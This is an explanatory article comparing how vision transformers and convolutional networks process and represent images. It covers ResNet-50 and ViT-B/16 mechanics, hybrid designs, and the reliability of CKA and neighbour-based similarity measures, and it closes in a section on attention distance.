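# Do vision transformers and convolutional networks represent images differently, and what does that mean for interpreting them?

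## How do convolutional networks and vision transformers process an image?

A convolutional neural network (CNN) analyses an image by sliding small learned filters over it. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into square patches and lets the patches exchange information through an operation called self-attention. CNNs date back to the 1980s and dominated computer vision from 2012, when a CNN called AlexNet succeeded on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million training photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues introduced the ViT in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). They applied the transformer, the design behind modern language models, to images almost unchanged, and matched or beat the best CNNs of the day at naming what a photograph shows.

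The two designs may reach equal accuracy in different ways. Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) investigated whether they do in a large comparison, *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* This section first follows one image through a typical network of each kind to show how they work.

### One image through ResNet-50

The CNN in these comparisons is usually ResNet-50, a 50-layer network introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015). A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels enters as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. The first layer has 64 filters, each a block of 7 by 7 by 3 learned weights. The network lays a filter over one spot, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it and adds up the products. Then it moves the filter two pixels along (a *stride* of 2) and repeats. Each of the 64 filters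 produces a 112 by 112 grid of sums, called a *feature map* or *channel*, with high values where the image resembles the filter's pattern.

Convolution has two assumptions built in. Each output depends only on a small neighbourhood of the input (*locality*), and the same weights apply at every position. If a dog moves twenty pixels to the right, the response to it moves ten positions to the right in the first feature map and otherwise stays the same. This is called *translation equivariance*.

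A pooling step then keeps only the largest value in each 3-by-3 window and halves the grid again. Sixteen blocks follow, grouped into four stages. Each block applies a 1-by-1 convolution, which mixes the channels at a single position, then a 3-by-3 convolution, which mixes neighbouring positions, and then another 1-by-1 convolution. From one stage to the next, the grid halves and the number of channels doubles.

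| Point in ResNet-50 | Grid | Channels | Numbers in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input image | 224 × 224 | 3 | 150,528 |
| After the first convolution | 112 × 112 | 64 | 802,816 |
| After stage 1 (3 blocks) | 56 × 56 | 256 | 802,816 |
| After stage 2 (4 blocks) | 28 × 28 | 512 | 401,408 |
| After stage 3 (6 blocks) | 14 × 14 | 1,024 | 200,704 |
| After stage 4 (3 blocks) | 7 × 7 | 2,048 | 100,352 |

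Near the end, the network averages each of the 2,048 channels over its 49 positions, a step called *global average pooling*. A last layer turns these averages into 1,000 class scores. This layer receives how strongly each channel responded overall, but not where in the image it responded.

Every block also has a *skip connection*, which adds the block's input to its output. If the block computes F(x) from its input x, it passes on F(x) + x, so information can reach later layers unchanged and the block only has to learn a correction. He and colleagues added these connections because very deep networks trained badly without them. Their plain 34-layer network had a higher error rate than their plain 18-layer one (28.5% against 27.9%). With skip connections, the 34-layer network had the lower error rate of the two, at 25.0%.

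### The same image through ViT-B/16

ViT-B/16, the base-sized ViT with 16-pixel patches, divides the image into a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, which a single learned linear map converts into a vector of 768 numbers, the patch's *token*. The model adds a learned *position embedding* to each token because a transformer has no other record of where a token came from. It also puts an extra token, the *CLS token*, at the front, for a total of 197. The CLS token doesn't correspond to any patch and starts out the same for every image.

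Twelve identical layers now update the tokens, each in two steps. The first is self-attention, which runs in twelve parallel units called *heads*. A head multiplies each token by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors of 64 numbers: a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. It compares token i's query with token j's key by taking their dot product, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. It divides the result by √64, or 8, to keep the scores in a moderate range. The softmax function then turns token i's 197 scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and token i's output is the average of all 197 values under those weights. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, and d = 64, the whole operation is

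$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \text{output} = AV.$$

The matrix A has 197 × 197 = 38,809 entries, which the ViT computes from the content of each image. A CNN's filter weights stay fixed after training, so it mixes neighbouring positions by the same rule in every image. With twelve heads in each of twelve layers, the ViT produces 144 such matrices per image, and people plot these as "attention maps".

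The second step is a small two-layer network, the *MLP*, which applies the same weights to each token separately. Skip connections run around both steps. The grid never shrinks, so the model carries 197 tokens of 768 numbers each from the first layer to the last. At the end, a classifier takes only the CLS token as input. Dosovitskiy and colleagues also tried averaging the patch tokens, as ResNet does with its final grid. This performed very poorly at first because of the learning rate, but once they corrected the rate, it worked about as well as using the CLS token.

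### How far one layer reaches

One attention layer can connect any two patches of an image, even those in opposite corners, while 3-by-3 convolutions without striding need many layers to span the image. *Vehicle Detection in Deep Learning* (2019) illustrates that two stacked 3-by-3 filters cover the same window as one 5-by-5 filter. Each further layer adds one pixel on each side, so L layers cover a window 2L + 1 pixels wide. A unit in the middle of a 224-pixel-wide image therefore needs 112 layers to depend on the full width.

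Practical CNNs use striding, which widens the window in fewer layers. In ResNet-50's third stage, neighbouring positions lie 16 image pixels apart, so a single 3-by-3 convolution there widens the window by 32 pixels, and the window becomes larger than the image before the stage ends. The window contains every pixel that could affect a unit, but the pixels that measurably do, called its *effective receptive field*, can be a smaller set. Similarly, an attention layer can connect distant patches but need not do so.

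Doubling an image's width and height quadruples the number of patches in a ViT and multiplies the number of attention weights by about sixteen. A ViT must also learn from data most of what convolution has built in. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that a small ViT did much worse than a ResNet-50 using similar compute when trained on 9 million images, but better when trained on 90 million or more.

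### Designs in between

Much of the work since 2020 has mixed the two designs, so the categories "CNN" and "transformer" overlap. *Swin Transformer* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2021) keeps attention but confines it to windows of 7 by 7 patches. Swin starts from 4-by-4-pixel patches, 3,136 of them in a 224-by-224-pixel image. Attention among all of these would need about 9.8 million weights per head, while attention inside 64 separate windows needs about 154,000. Every second layer shifts the windows by three patches so that information can cross their borders. Between stages, Swin merges each 2-by-2 group of tokens into one, which gives grid widths of 56, 28, 14 and 7, the same as ResNet's.

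Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, built ConvNeXt by changing ResNet-50 step by step to make it more like Swin, without adding attention. They first kept the architecture and changed only the training recipe to the kind used for transformers: 300 passes through the data instead of 90, a newer optimiser and heavier distortion of the training images. This raised ImageNet accuracy from 76.1% to 78.8%. They then changed the architecture, including adding a first layer that cuts the image into patches, filters that each cover a single channel, and a larger 7-by-7 window, and using fewer activation and normalisation layers. Accuracy reached 82.0%, against 81.3% for the comparable Swin. In a further test, they gave ConvNeXt blocks the ViT's constant 14-by-14 grid and got 82.0%, against 81.8% for ViT-B.

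Training alone accounted for 2.7 of the 5.9 points of improvement over the old ResNet-50, or nearly half. Any study that compares a 2015-style ResNet with a ViT trained with a modern recipe therefore compares training methods as well as architectures, and many well-known comparisons do this.

Hybrid networks use both convolution and attention. The simplest kind runs a CNN first and feeds its feature map to a transformer in place of raw patches. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that this helped small models slightly and large ones not at all. Other hybrids, such as CvT, build convolution into the transformer itself. *Evaluating Graphical Perception Capabilities of Vision Transformers* (Poonam, Vázquez and Ropinski, 2026) uses CvT, the plain ViT and Swin as three representative transformer designs. Networks with "ViT" in their names can also be hybrids or CNNs. *Encoder Winners Do Not Reliably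 Transfer Across VLA Backbone Scale* (2026) uses both FastViT, a hybrid, and RepViT, a CNN for mobile devices.

### What the networks learn from

Three training objectives are common, and each works with either architecture. *Supervised* training uses images that people have labelled and adjusts the network's weights to predict each label.

*Self-supervised* training uses no labels. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) introduced DINO, a method in which two copies of one network receive different crops of the same image. The "student" learns to reproduce the output of the "teacher", whose weights are a running average of the student's past weights. The teacher gets only large crops, while the student also gets small ones, so the student has to learn to predict the teacher's output for most of the scene from a small part of it.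 Two adjustments to the teacher's output keep the networks from producing the same output for every image.

The third objective is *image-text matching*, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) used for CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They collected 400 million captioned images from the internet. An image encoder and a text encoder each produce a vector, and training moves the vectors of true pairs closer together and those of mismatched pairs farther apart. Radford and colleagues trained five ResNets and three ViTs this way.

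The training objective can greatly change what a network learns, even when the architecture stays the same. Object outlines drawn from only a ViT's attention weights overlap with the true outlines by 45.9% after DINO training and by 27.3% after supervised training, according to the review *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025).

The leading general-purpose vision encoders of 2026 are mostly ViTs. *RADIO1D* (Heinrich, Ranzinger and colleagues, 2026) singles out two, SigLIP and DINOv3. (Heinrich and colleagues work at NVIDIA, which develops a rival encoder.) The SigLIP family is trained to match images with text, and it supplies the vision component of many models that combine images and language, including Qwen3-VL. DINOv3, Meta's self-supervised successor to DINO, excels at tasks that require an output for every part of the image, such as outlining objects or estimating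 depth. The training objectives have also begun to merge. SigLIP 2 adds captioning, self-distillation and the prediction of masked patches to its matching loss (*Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, 2026).

CNNs are still used where computing power is limited. Meta's *Introducing DINOv3* presents ConvNeXt versions of the model for running on devices. According to *DINOv3* (2025), these and the smaller ViTs were all made from one model of 7 billion parameters by *distillation*, in which a small network is trained to imitate a large one. *UltraBench 2* (2026) lists the ViT-B at 86 million parameters and the ConvNeXt-Base at 89 million. Pairs like this, close in size and distilled from the same model, are much better for comparing architectures than a ResNet and a ViT from different laboratories.

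### Looking inside

A layer's *representation* of an image is the set of numbers the layer produces for it. These numbers form a 7 by 7 by 2,048 array at the end of ResNet-50 and a 197 by 768 array at every layer of ViT-B/16. Two networks can give a photograph the same label even when their representations of it are quite different. Measures such as centered kernel alignment (CKA) score how similarly two layers arrange the same set of images.

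A *linear probe* tests what information a layer makes available. The researcher freezes the network and trains a linear classifier on that layer's output. High accuracy shows that the information is easy to read from the layer, but not that the network uses it. The measured gap between two networks can also depend on the test. Caron and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 and a ViT of similar size with DINO, and linear probes on them reached 75.3% and 77.0% on ImageNet. With a nearest-neighbour classifier, which needs no training and labels each image by a vote among the most similar stored images, the scores were 67.5% and 74.5%.

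A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that rewrites a layer's activity as a few features from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope each feature will correspond to one recognisable thing, such as fur or a wheel, which is often not true of single units in the original network. An *attribution map* is a heatmap that scores how much each region of the image contributed to a prediction. *Faithfulness* is how well an explanation matches what the model used. For example, a heatmap that covers the dog in a picture of a dog can look right to a person but be unfaithful because the network relied on the leash.

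All of these tools depend on how a network arranges its representations. A heatmap drawn from ResNet-50's last grid has 49 cells, and the reader takes each cell to stand for the part of the image beneath it. Convolution partly supports this interpretation, because each cell is computed from a neighbourhood centred on its own position. A ViT has a finer grid of 196 tokens, but from the first attention layer onward a token may contain information from any patch, and the classifier may use only a CLS token, which has no location. Skip connections counteract this mixing by carrying each patch's original content to later layers, and which effect is stronger has to be measured.

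How a network processes an image has practical consequences, and not only for classifiers. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* that when a language model answers questions about pictures, the vision encoder determines what visual information reaches it. Later stages can't use a detail that the encoder drops. For a classifier, suppose an auditor wants to know whether a skin-cancer model responded to the lesion or to the ruler next to it. If the model is a ViT and the token over the ruler mostly holds information about the lesion, a heatmap built from tokens will give the auditor the wrong answer.

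## How similar are the two networks layer by layer, and can the measurement be trusted?

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares a ResNet layer with a ViT layer by running the same images through both networks and measuring, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far images that get similar numbers in one layer also get similar numbers in the other. The layers can't be compared number by number because ResNet-50 produces 802,816 numbers for an image after its first convolution, while each layer of ViT-B/16 produces 151,296, and no unit in one network has a known counterpart in the other. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues proposed CKA for comparing neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), and Raghu and colleagues used it two years later to compare ViTs with ResNets.

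### Computing CKA

The same m images pass through both networks. One layer's output is a matrix X, with a row for each image and a column for each unit, and the other layer's output is a matrix Y, arranged the same way. Linear CKA, the usual version, compares X and Y in four steps.

1. Subtract each column's average from that column, so that only the differences between images remain.
2. Multiply each matrix by its own transpose to get K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. The entry K<sub>ij</sub> is the dot product of the rows for images i and j, which is large when the layer responds to both in the same way. K and L both measure m by m, however many units the layers have.
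3. Multiply K and L entry by entry and add up the products. The sum is large if the same pairs of images have high entries in both. Dividing it by (m − 1)² gives a quantity called the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC.
4. Divide by the overall sizes of K and L, so that the score can't exceed 1.

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}}$$

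For a small example, take photographs of a dog, a cat and a truck, and two layers with one unit each. The first layer's values for the three images are (1, 0, −1) and the second layer's are (1, −1, 0). Both sets already average zero, so step 1 changes nothing, and step 2 gives

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & -1\\ 0 & 0 & 0\\ -1 & 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad L = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 0\\ -1 & 1 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

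Only the top-left entry is non-zero in both matrices, so the products of matching entries add up to 1. The squared entries of each matrix add up to 4, whose square root is 2, so CKA is 1 / (2 × 2) = 0.25. With one unit per layer, linear CKA is the squared correlation, here 0.5². Both layers give the dog the highest value, but they rank the cat and the truck in opposite orders.

Some changes to a layer don't affect the score. Step 1 removes any constant added to a unit, and step 4 cancels any scaling of the whole layer. Rotating or reflecting the space, which includes reordering the units, doesn't change the dot products, because (XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ for any orthogonal matrix Q. In the example, the score is still 0.25 after flipping the second layer's signs to (−1, 1, 0).

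Stretching one direction more than the others changes CKA. Kornblith and colleagues wanted this sensitivity because some older measures ignore every invertible linear change. When a layer has at least as many units as there are images, such a change can move the images into practically any arrangement, so those measures give the same result for every pair of layers. However, CKA's sensitivity also means that the directions in which the images vary most dominate the score.

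### The 2021 heatmaps

Raghu and colleagues compared four ViTs, from ViT-B/32 to the much larger ViT-H/14, with ResNet-50 and a double-width ResNet-152. They trained both families on the same data, JFT-300M, Google's internal collection of about 300 million images. To keep the matrices manageable, they computed CKA on batches of 1,024 images, using 10,240 images in total, and averaged 20 repeats. Using batches as small as 128 images, or only 2,560 images in total, did not noticeably change the results.

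They then plotted the score for every pair of layers within a network as a heatmap. They counted intermediate outputs, such as those of normalisation steps, as layers too, so the layer numbers in their plots run higher than the networks' names suggest. The ViT heatmaps were fairly even, with high scores between the lower and higher layers. The ResNet heatmaps showed distinct stages, with layers similar within a stage but the lower layers much less similar to the higher ones. In later experiments in the same paper, they traced the evenness of the ViT heatmaps largely to the ViTs' skip connections.

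Raghu and colleagues found that the lower half of the ResNet's layers resembled roughly the lowest quarter of the ViT's, and the upper half resembled about the next third. The top third of the ViT had no close match in the ResNet, which they suggest is probably because those layers mainly work on the CLS token. Other pairs of models showed a similar pattern. For example, the lowest 100 layers of ResNet-152 best matched the lowest 30 of ViT-H/14. They took this to mean that a ResNet needs more layers than a ViT to compute similar representations.

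An appendix applies the same analysis to MLP-Mixer, which cuts images into patches like a ViT but mixes them using fixed learned weights instead of attention. Its layers fell into two distinct blocks, but overall it looked more like a ViT than a ResNet. This preliminary result suggests that attention alone doesn't explain the difference between ViTs and ResNets.

### One image can change the score

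If we add a fourth photograph to the three-image example and both layers give it the value 10, the layers' centred values become (−1.5, −2.5, −3.5, 7.5) and (−1.5, −3.5, −2.5, 7.5). CKA rises from 0.25 to (76/77)², or about 0.97. The two layers still put the cat and the truck in opposite orders, but the new image is so far from the others that it dominates both matrices.

An outlier can also lower the score. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, started with two identical copies of a layer's output and, in one copy, moved a group of images S away from the others in a straight line. They proved that as the distance grows, linear CKA between the copies approaches

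$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\lVert \text{mean of } S\rVert^2}{\text{mean of } \lVert x\rVert^2}\cdot\sqrt{D}.$$

ρ is the share of the images that belong to S, the means are taken over the original positions, and D is the effective number of directions in which the images vary. For a single outlier among 10,000 images, the first factor is about 0.0001. If the outlier started at a typical distance from the centre and D is 100, the limit is about 0.001, even though the other 9,999 images haven't moved relative to one another.

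A shift of this kind doesn't have to affect what a network does, because the next layer can be insensitive to the direction of the shift. Davari and colleagues showed this on a small CNN trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They moved part of the data in a direction that didn't cross any boundary between classes. CKA between the original and altered versions fell to nearly 0, while the same linear classifier still sorted both with over 90% accuracy.

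They also retrained the CNN to produce whatever heatmap they chose, while penalising any change in its outputs. A version in which all layers resembled one another reached 85.5% accuracy, and one in which the layers differed as much as possible reached 85.4%, compared with 85.9% for the original. Other versions had heatmaps shaped like a Christmas tree or a goblin, with about the same accuracy. The method also worked on vision transformers.

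These experiments show that a network's heatmap doesn't determine how well the network works, but they don't show that the heatmaps from 2021 are accidents. Ordinary training doesn't aim for any particular heatmap, and Raghu and colleagues found the same contrast in several models of each family. Davari and colleagues write that the troublesome shifts may never occur in many applications. But such shifts can arise unintentionally. For example, earlier researchers had seen large blocks of similar layers in very wide and deep CNNs, and later traced the blocks to a few dominant images.

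In another experiment, they compared a CNN trained normally on CIFAR-10 with one trained to memorise random labels and one with random, untrained weights. In the early layers, CKA between the normal network and each of the others was high, even though their filters looked completely different and they were not equally useful when tested with linear probes. Early layers are close to the input, so photographs with similar pixels probably produce similar activations in almost any network. A high score between the lower layers of a ResNet and a ViT is therefore weak evidence that the two have learned the same thing.

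### More units than images

CKA is also biased when layers have many more units than there are images. The diagonal of K holds each image's dot product with itself, which is never negative. If a layer has very many unrelated units, the products between different images are tiny by comparison, so K looks like a matrix with equal values on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The same happens to L, so the two matrices match even if the layers are unrelated.

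Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, cite an approximation for layers filled with random numbers. With N images and layers of P₁ and P₂ units, it simplifies to

$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \sqrt{\frac{P_1}{P_1+N+1}\cdot\frac{P_2}{P_2+N+1}}.$$

Replacing the activations of ResNet-50's first convolution and a ViT-B/16 layer with the same number of random values would give a similarity score of about 0.996 on a batch of 1,024 images. Trained networks still have some of this inflation, but less, because their units are strongly correlated and vary in far fewer directions.

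A corrected version of CKA in effect takes the diagonal out of the comparison. Its score can range from −1 to 1 and averages zero for unrelated layers. Murphy and colleagues tested it by comparing a random matrix for 1,024 samples with other random matrices of 10 to 250,000 columns. The ordinary score rose with the number of columns, while the corrected one stayed at zero. They also compared CNN layers with recordings of brain activity from people looking at the same pictures. When they shuffled the recordings so that each was matched with the wrong picture, the corrected score fell to zero, but ordinary CKA barely dropped for brain scans and didn't drop at all for magnetic recordings.

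Raghu and colleagues used an approximation of the corrected version, so this criticism largely doesn't apply to their heatmaps. Their sample size also looks adequate. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) reports stable linear CKA values between pairs of six models with 10,000 ImageNet images. Versions of CKA that focus on close neighbours still varied somewhat more, even with 30,000 images.

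Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out another problem with summarising two networks by their best-matching pair of layers. Deeper networks have more pairs to compare, so the highest score rises by chance alone. The researchers correct for this by shuffling the images in one network many times, recomputing the highest score each time, and counting only what exceeds the range of the shuffled scores. When they used this correction to test the hypothesis that large models of all kinds, including language models, are converging on one representation of the world, most of the convergence in CKA-type scores disappeared. Agreement remained on which items are each other's nearest neighbours, but not on how far apart they are.

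Two layers can therefore group images alike and still get a low CKA. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves that this can happen even if both layers rank all distances between images in the same order. One layer only has to stretch the long distances more than the short ones. So a low score between the top of a ViT and every layer of a ResNet could reflect different neighbours or only different spacing.

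### Testing the measures on known cases

A good way to judge a similarity measure is to test it on networks whose similarities are already known. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that does this for 24 measures, using 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs. Its vision models include ResNets, ViTs and VGG, an older CNN family.

Two of its six tests check whether networks with more similar representations also have more similar accuracy, or make more similar predictions on individual images. Three others use groups of networks that differ in how many of their training labels are random, how reliably an artificial clue in the input predicts the label, or how heavily the training inputs are distorted. A measure passes these three if it rates networks in the same group as more similar than networks in different groups. The sixth test checks whether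 layers closer together in a network get higher similarity scores.

No measure did best throughout. Averaged over the tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity, which Klabunde and colleagues call a rarely used measure, ranked first for vision. It takes an image's nearest neighbours in each of the two layers being compared and divides the number that appear in both lists by the number that appear in either.

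Eighth place doesn't make CKA a poor choice for heatmaps, because the layer-order test is the closest to that use. In the detailed results for a ResNet-18 on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, CKA's scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the closeness of the layers, compared with 0.55 for Jaccard similarity. Several other measures reached 0.97. CKA also perfectly separated the networks with random labels and artificial clues. Its correlation with differences in predictions was only 0.30 (Jaccard's was 0.36), so neither score is a good guide to whether two such networks will make the same mistakes.

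The benchmark ranks the similarity measures separately for each architecture, and five of its six tests use only the last layer. It therefore doesn't test the comparison that matters most here, between a CNN layer and a ViT layer at a different depth.

### Comparing neighbours instead

Mahaut and Baroni (2026), in *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*, repeated the layer-by-layer comparison with newer models and a measure based on neighbours, called *information imbalance*. For each image, they find its nearest neighbour in layer A. Then they look up that neighbour's rank in layer B, where rank 1 is the nearest image, rank 2 the next nearest, and so on. With N images, the measure is

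$$\Delta(A \to B) \approx \frac{1}{N/2}\cdot\frac{r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_N}{N},$$

where r<sub>i</sub> is the rank in B of image i's nearest neighbour in A. In other words, it is the average rank divided by N/2. If the nearest neighbours are the same in both layers, the result is close to 0. If B's neighbours are random with respect to A's, the average rank is about N/2 and the result is about 1. Low values therefore mean high similarity, the reverse of CKA. With the 10,000 images that Mahaut and Baroni used, an average rank of 1,000 gives 0.2.

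An image far from all the others usually has little influence on the average, because it changes only its own term and those of any images that had it as their nearest neighbour. The result also depends on which layer is used to predict the other. If layer A separates images by colour and species, and layer B only by species, A may predict the neighbours in B better than B predicts those in A.

The main comparison used four models.

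| Model | Parameters | Design | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| iGPT | 1,362 million | Transformer | Predicting the next pixel |
| DINOv2 | 1,136 million | ViT | Self-supervised, with distillation |
| ConvNeXt | 350 million | CNN | ImageNet labels |
| ViT | 304 million | ViT | ImageNet labels |

Three of the four models process images in a similar order. Their early layers best matched each other, as did their middle layers and their late layers. In the early layers of all four, more than 48% of an image's ten nearest neighbours shared a simple property with it, such as warm colours, many edges or a rough texture, compared with about 15% by chance. In ViT, ConvNeXt and DINOv2, later layers increasingly grouped images by what they showed.

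The exception is iGPT, whose layers all resembled one another, with imbalances of at most 0.15. It grouped images by content best in its middle layers, though only weakly, and lost much of that grouping in later layers. This makes sense for a model that has to predict pixels. Since iGPT is a transformer, the transformer design doesn't by itself guarantee the usual progression.

The imbalance grew smoothly with the distance between layers in the two ViTs, DINOv2 and the supervised ViT, but fluctuated in ConvNeXt, the CNN. Measured against the middle layer, ConvNeXt's imbalance was around 0.2 at layer 5, rose to 0.3 at layer 6 and fell below 0.2 at layer 7. The standard deviation of layer-to-layer changes was 0.1 or more in ConvNeXt and below 0.05 in the other three models. Mahaut and Baroni ruled out a small sample as the cause by repeating the analysis with up to 100,000 images.

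Mahaut and Baroni then trained linear probes on every layer to recognise one ImageNet class at a time. For iGPT and the ViT, accuracy mostly changed gradually with depth. For ConvNeXt, accuracy on many classes rose and fell sharply between layers. In an extreme case, "pizza", it reached 100% early on, dropped to 50% for a few layers and later spiked again. Different classes also peaked at different layers, which they take as a sign that ConvNeXt's layers specialise.

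The individual curves may be noisy. The probes used the ImageNet validation set, which has 50 images per class, with only a tenth of it kept for testing, so each probe was probably tested on about five images of its class. This noise should affect all four models, however, and ConvNeXt still stood out. When the researchers trained ordinary probes to distinguish all the classes of a dataset at once, ConvNeXt's accuracy rose much more smoothly. The jumps therefore reflect changes in which distinctions are easy to read from a layer, while the total amount of readable information grows steadily.

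Mahaut and Baroni suggest that the locality of convolution, which attention heads don't share, may cause the irregular changes. They didn't test this by changing the architecture, and their four models differ in training objective and size as well as in design. Only ConvNeXt and the supervised ViT share an objective.

In their additional models, ConvNeXts trained without labels, including the DINOv3 version, changed much more smoothly from layer to layer than the supervised ones, though still less smoothly than the ViTs. The training objective therefore accounts for part of the irregularity, and the CNN design may account for the rest. The objective also affects what the last layers keep. The two models trained on labels, one from each family, lost much of their grouping by colour, edges and texture towards the end, while DINOv2 kept it. DINOv2's last layers were also the hardest to predict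 from the other models.

### Which of the 2021 findings hold up?

The best-supported finding is that representations change more gradually through a ViT than through a CNN. This holds for both CKA and a neighbour-based measure that doesn't share CKA's sensitivity to outliers, for both the old ResNets and ConvNeXt, and for models trained with and without labels. How representations change through a CNN is less settled. Raghu and colleagues saw a few broad stages, while Mahaut and Baroni saw back-and-forth changes between neighbouring layers in the largest ConvNeXt. Three smaller ConvNeXts had sharp breaks and a wide band of similar layers in the middle, a pattern that looks more like that of the ResNets. A probe result from one layer of a supervised ConvNeXt may therefore not hold for the next layer, whereas in a ViT it usually will.

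Not all ViTs have uniform representations across their layers. In *Tracing Representation Progression*, Jiang, Zhou and Zhu (2024) trained DeiT-S, a small ViT, from scratch on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, then measured the angle between an image's CLS tokens in different layers. The upper layers were nearly alike in the model trained on CIFAR-10. With ImageNet training, similarity fell steadily as the distance between layers grew, and CLS tokens from layers far apart were almost at right angles. The angle measure followed the same trend as CKA, so the choice of measure doesn't explain the decline. The choice of token might explain it, because Raghu and colleagues compared whole layers, where the CLS token is one of many, and the patch tokens could stay similar while the CLS token changes.

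There is less support for the claim that the first half of a ResNet's layers match the first quarter of a ViT's. The claim depends on high CKA scores between early layers, which even an untrained network can produce, and on how many intermediate outputs count as layers. Mahaut and Baroni found that layers at about the same relative depth match best, with no sign that the early layers of their ViT match a larger share of the convolutional network. They used a ConvNeXt instead of a ResNet and trained neither model on JFT-300M, so their result doesn't directly refute the claim. Both studies support a shared order, with early layers matching early layers.

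Whether the last layers differ depends heavily on the measure. In *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025) compared 35 models trained on the same 1,000-class ImageNet data, grouped into six families by architecture and by whether training used labels. For each measure they calculated d′, the gap between the average similarity within families and the average similarity between them, divided by the typical spread. Linear CKA separated the families clearly, with a d′ of 3.91. Linear predictivity measures how well a linear map can reconstruct one layer's output from another's, and its d′ was only 2.02, according to the shorter *Measuring the Measures* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2025). Much of the information in one family's final representation is therefore also available in another's, but arranged differently.

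Wu and colleagues treat a high d′ as a sign of a good measure, and they acknowledge that this assumes the families should differ. CKA's 3.91 and linear predictivity's 2.02 are equally valid answers to whether they do, but they describe different properties. CKA also separated CNNs trained with labels from CNNs trained without them, so a gap between two models on this scale needn't come from their architecture. The models look more alike when compared by nearest neighbours. When Mahaut and Baroni looked up the nearest neighbours of a photograph of a dog, two of the top three were the same in the late layers of ViT, ConvNeXt and DINOv2.

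In theory, such disagreements between measures should fade under certain conditions. Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove in *Contravariance Theory* that if two networks solve a hard enough task with no units to spare, and a linear map connects their representations in two adjacent layers, then their individual units must also match, so strict and lenient measures would agree. The proof assumes networks with similar layer structures, which a ResNet and a ViT don't have, and large vision models usually have plenty of spare units. The choice of measure still mattered a great deal in the 35 models that Wu and colleagues compared.

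A more direct test, called *model stitching*, joins the lower part of one network to the upper part of another with a small trained layer and checks whether the combination still works. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) compared stitching results with CKA on CIFAR-10 and a 100-class version of ImageNet. In a variant that used specially constructed images, the two could differ considerably. Stitching results are easier to interpret because they show whether one network can use what another has computed, while a CKA of, say, 0.6 has no such meaning on its own.

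## How does information spread across the image and up through the layers?

Raghu and colleagues attributed the gradual change through a ViT's layers to both self-attention and skip connections. Self-attention can gather information from the whole image at the first layer, so later layers have less left to gather.

### How far attention reaches

*Mean attention distance* measures how far across the image an attention head gathers information. For one query patch, it is the average distance in pixels to all patches, weighted by the head's attention to each. Researchers then average over query patches and images. If a head gives a weight of 0.8 to the query's own patch and 0.2 to a patch 100 pixels away, the distance is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 100 = 20 pixels. A head that weights every patch of a 224-pixel-wide image equally has a distance of about 117 pixels.

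Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced the measure for ViTs as a counterpart to the size of a CNN's receptive field. In the lower layers of their models, some heads attended to much of the image, while others attended only to the area around the query. In the upper half, most heads attended widely. Raghu and colleagues found the same pattern in ViTs trained on JFT-300M when they averaged the measure across 5,000 images. The two lowest layers had both local and global heads, and the two highest had only global ones.

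Average attention distance doesn't show how a head spreads its attention. A head that splits its weight evenly between its own patch and one 200 pixels away has the same average as a head that attends only to patches 100 pixels away. The average also doesn't show what a head does with the information. Raghu and colleagues therefore grouped first-layer heads from most local to most global and computed CKA between each group's output and the lower layers of a ResNet. Similarity fell steadily as attention distance grew, so the global heads produce different features. However, an untrained ViT with the same mixture of heads might show the same decline, because the outputs of local heads and small filters both depend mainly on nearby pixels.

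The amount of training data also mattered. When Raghu and colleagues trained ViT-L/16 and ViT-H/14 on ImageNet alone, the lowest layers didn't learn to attend locally, and both models were much less accurate than after training on JFT-300M. The smaller ViT-B/32 learned local attention heads and performed about equally well with either dataset. Raghu and colleagues took this as a sign that early local processing, which CNNs have built in, is important for good performance.

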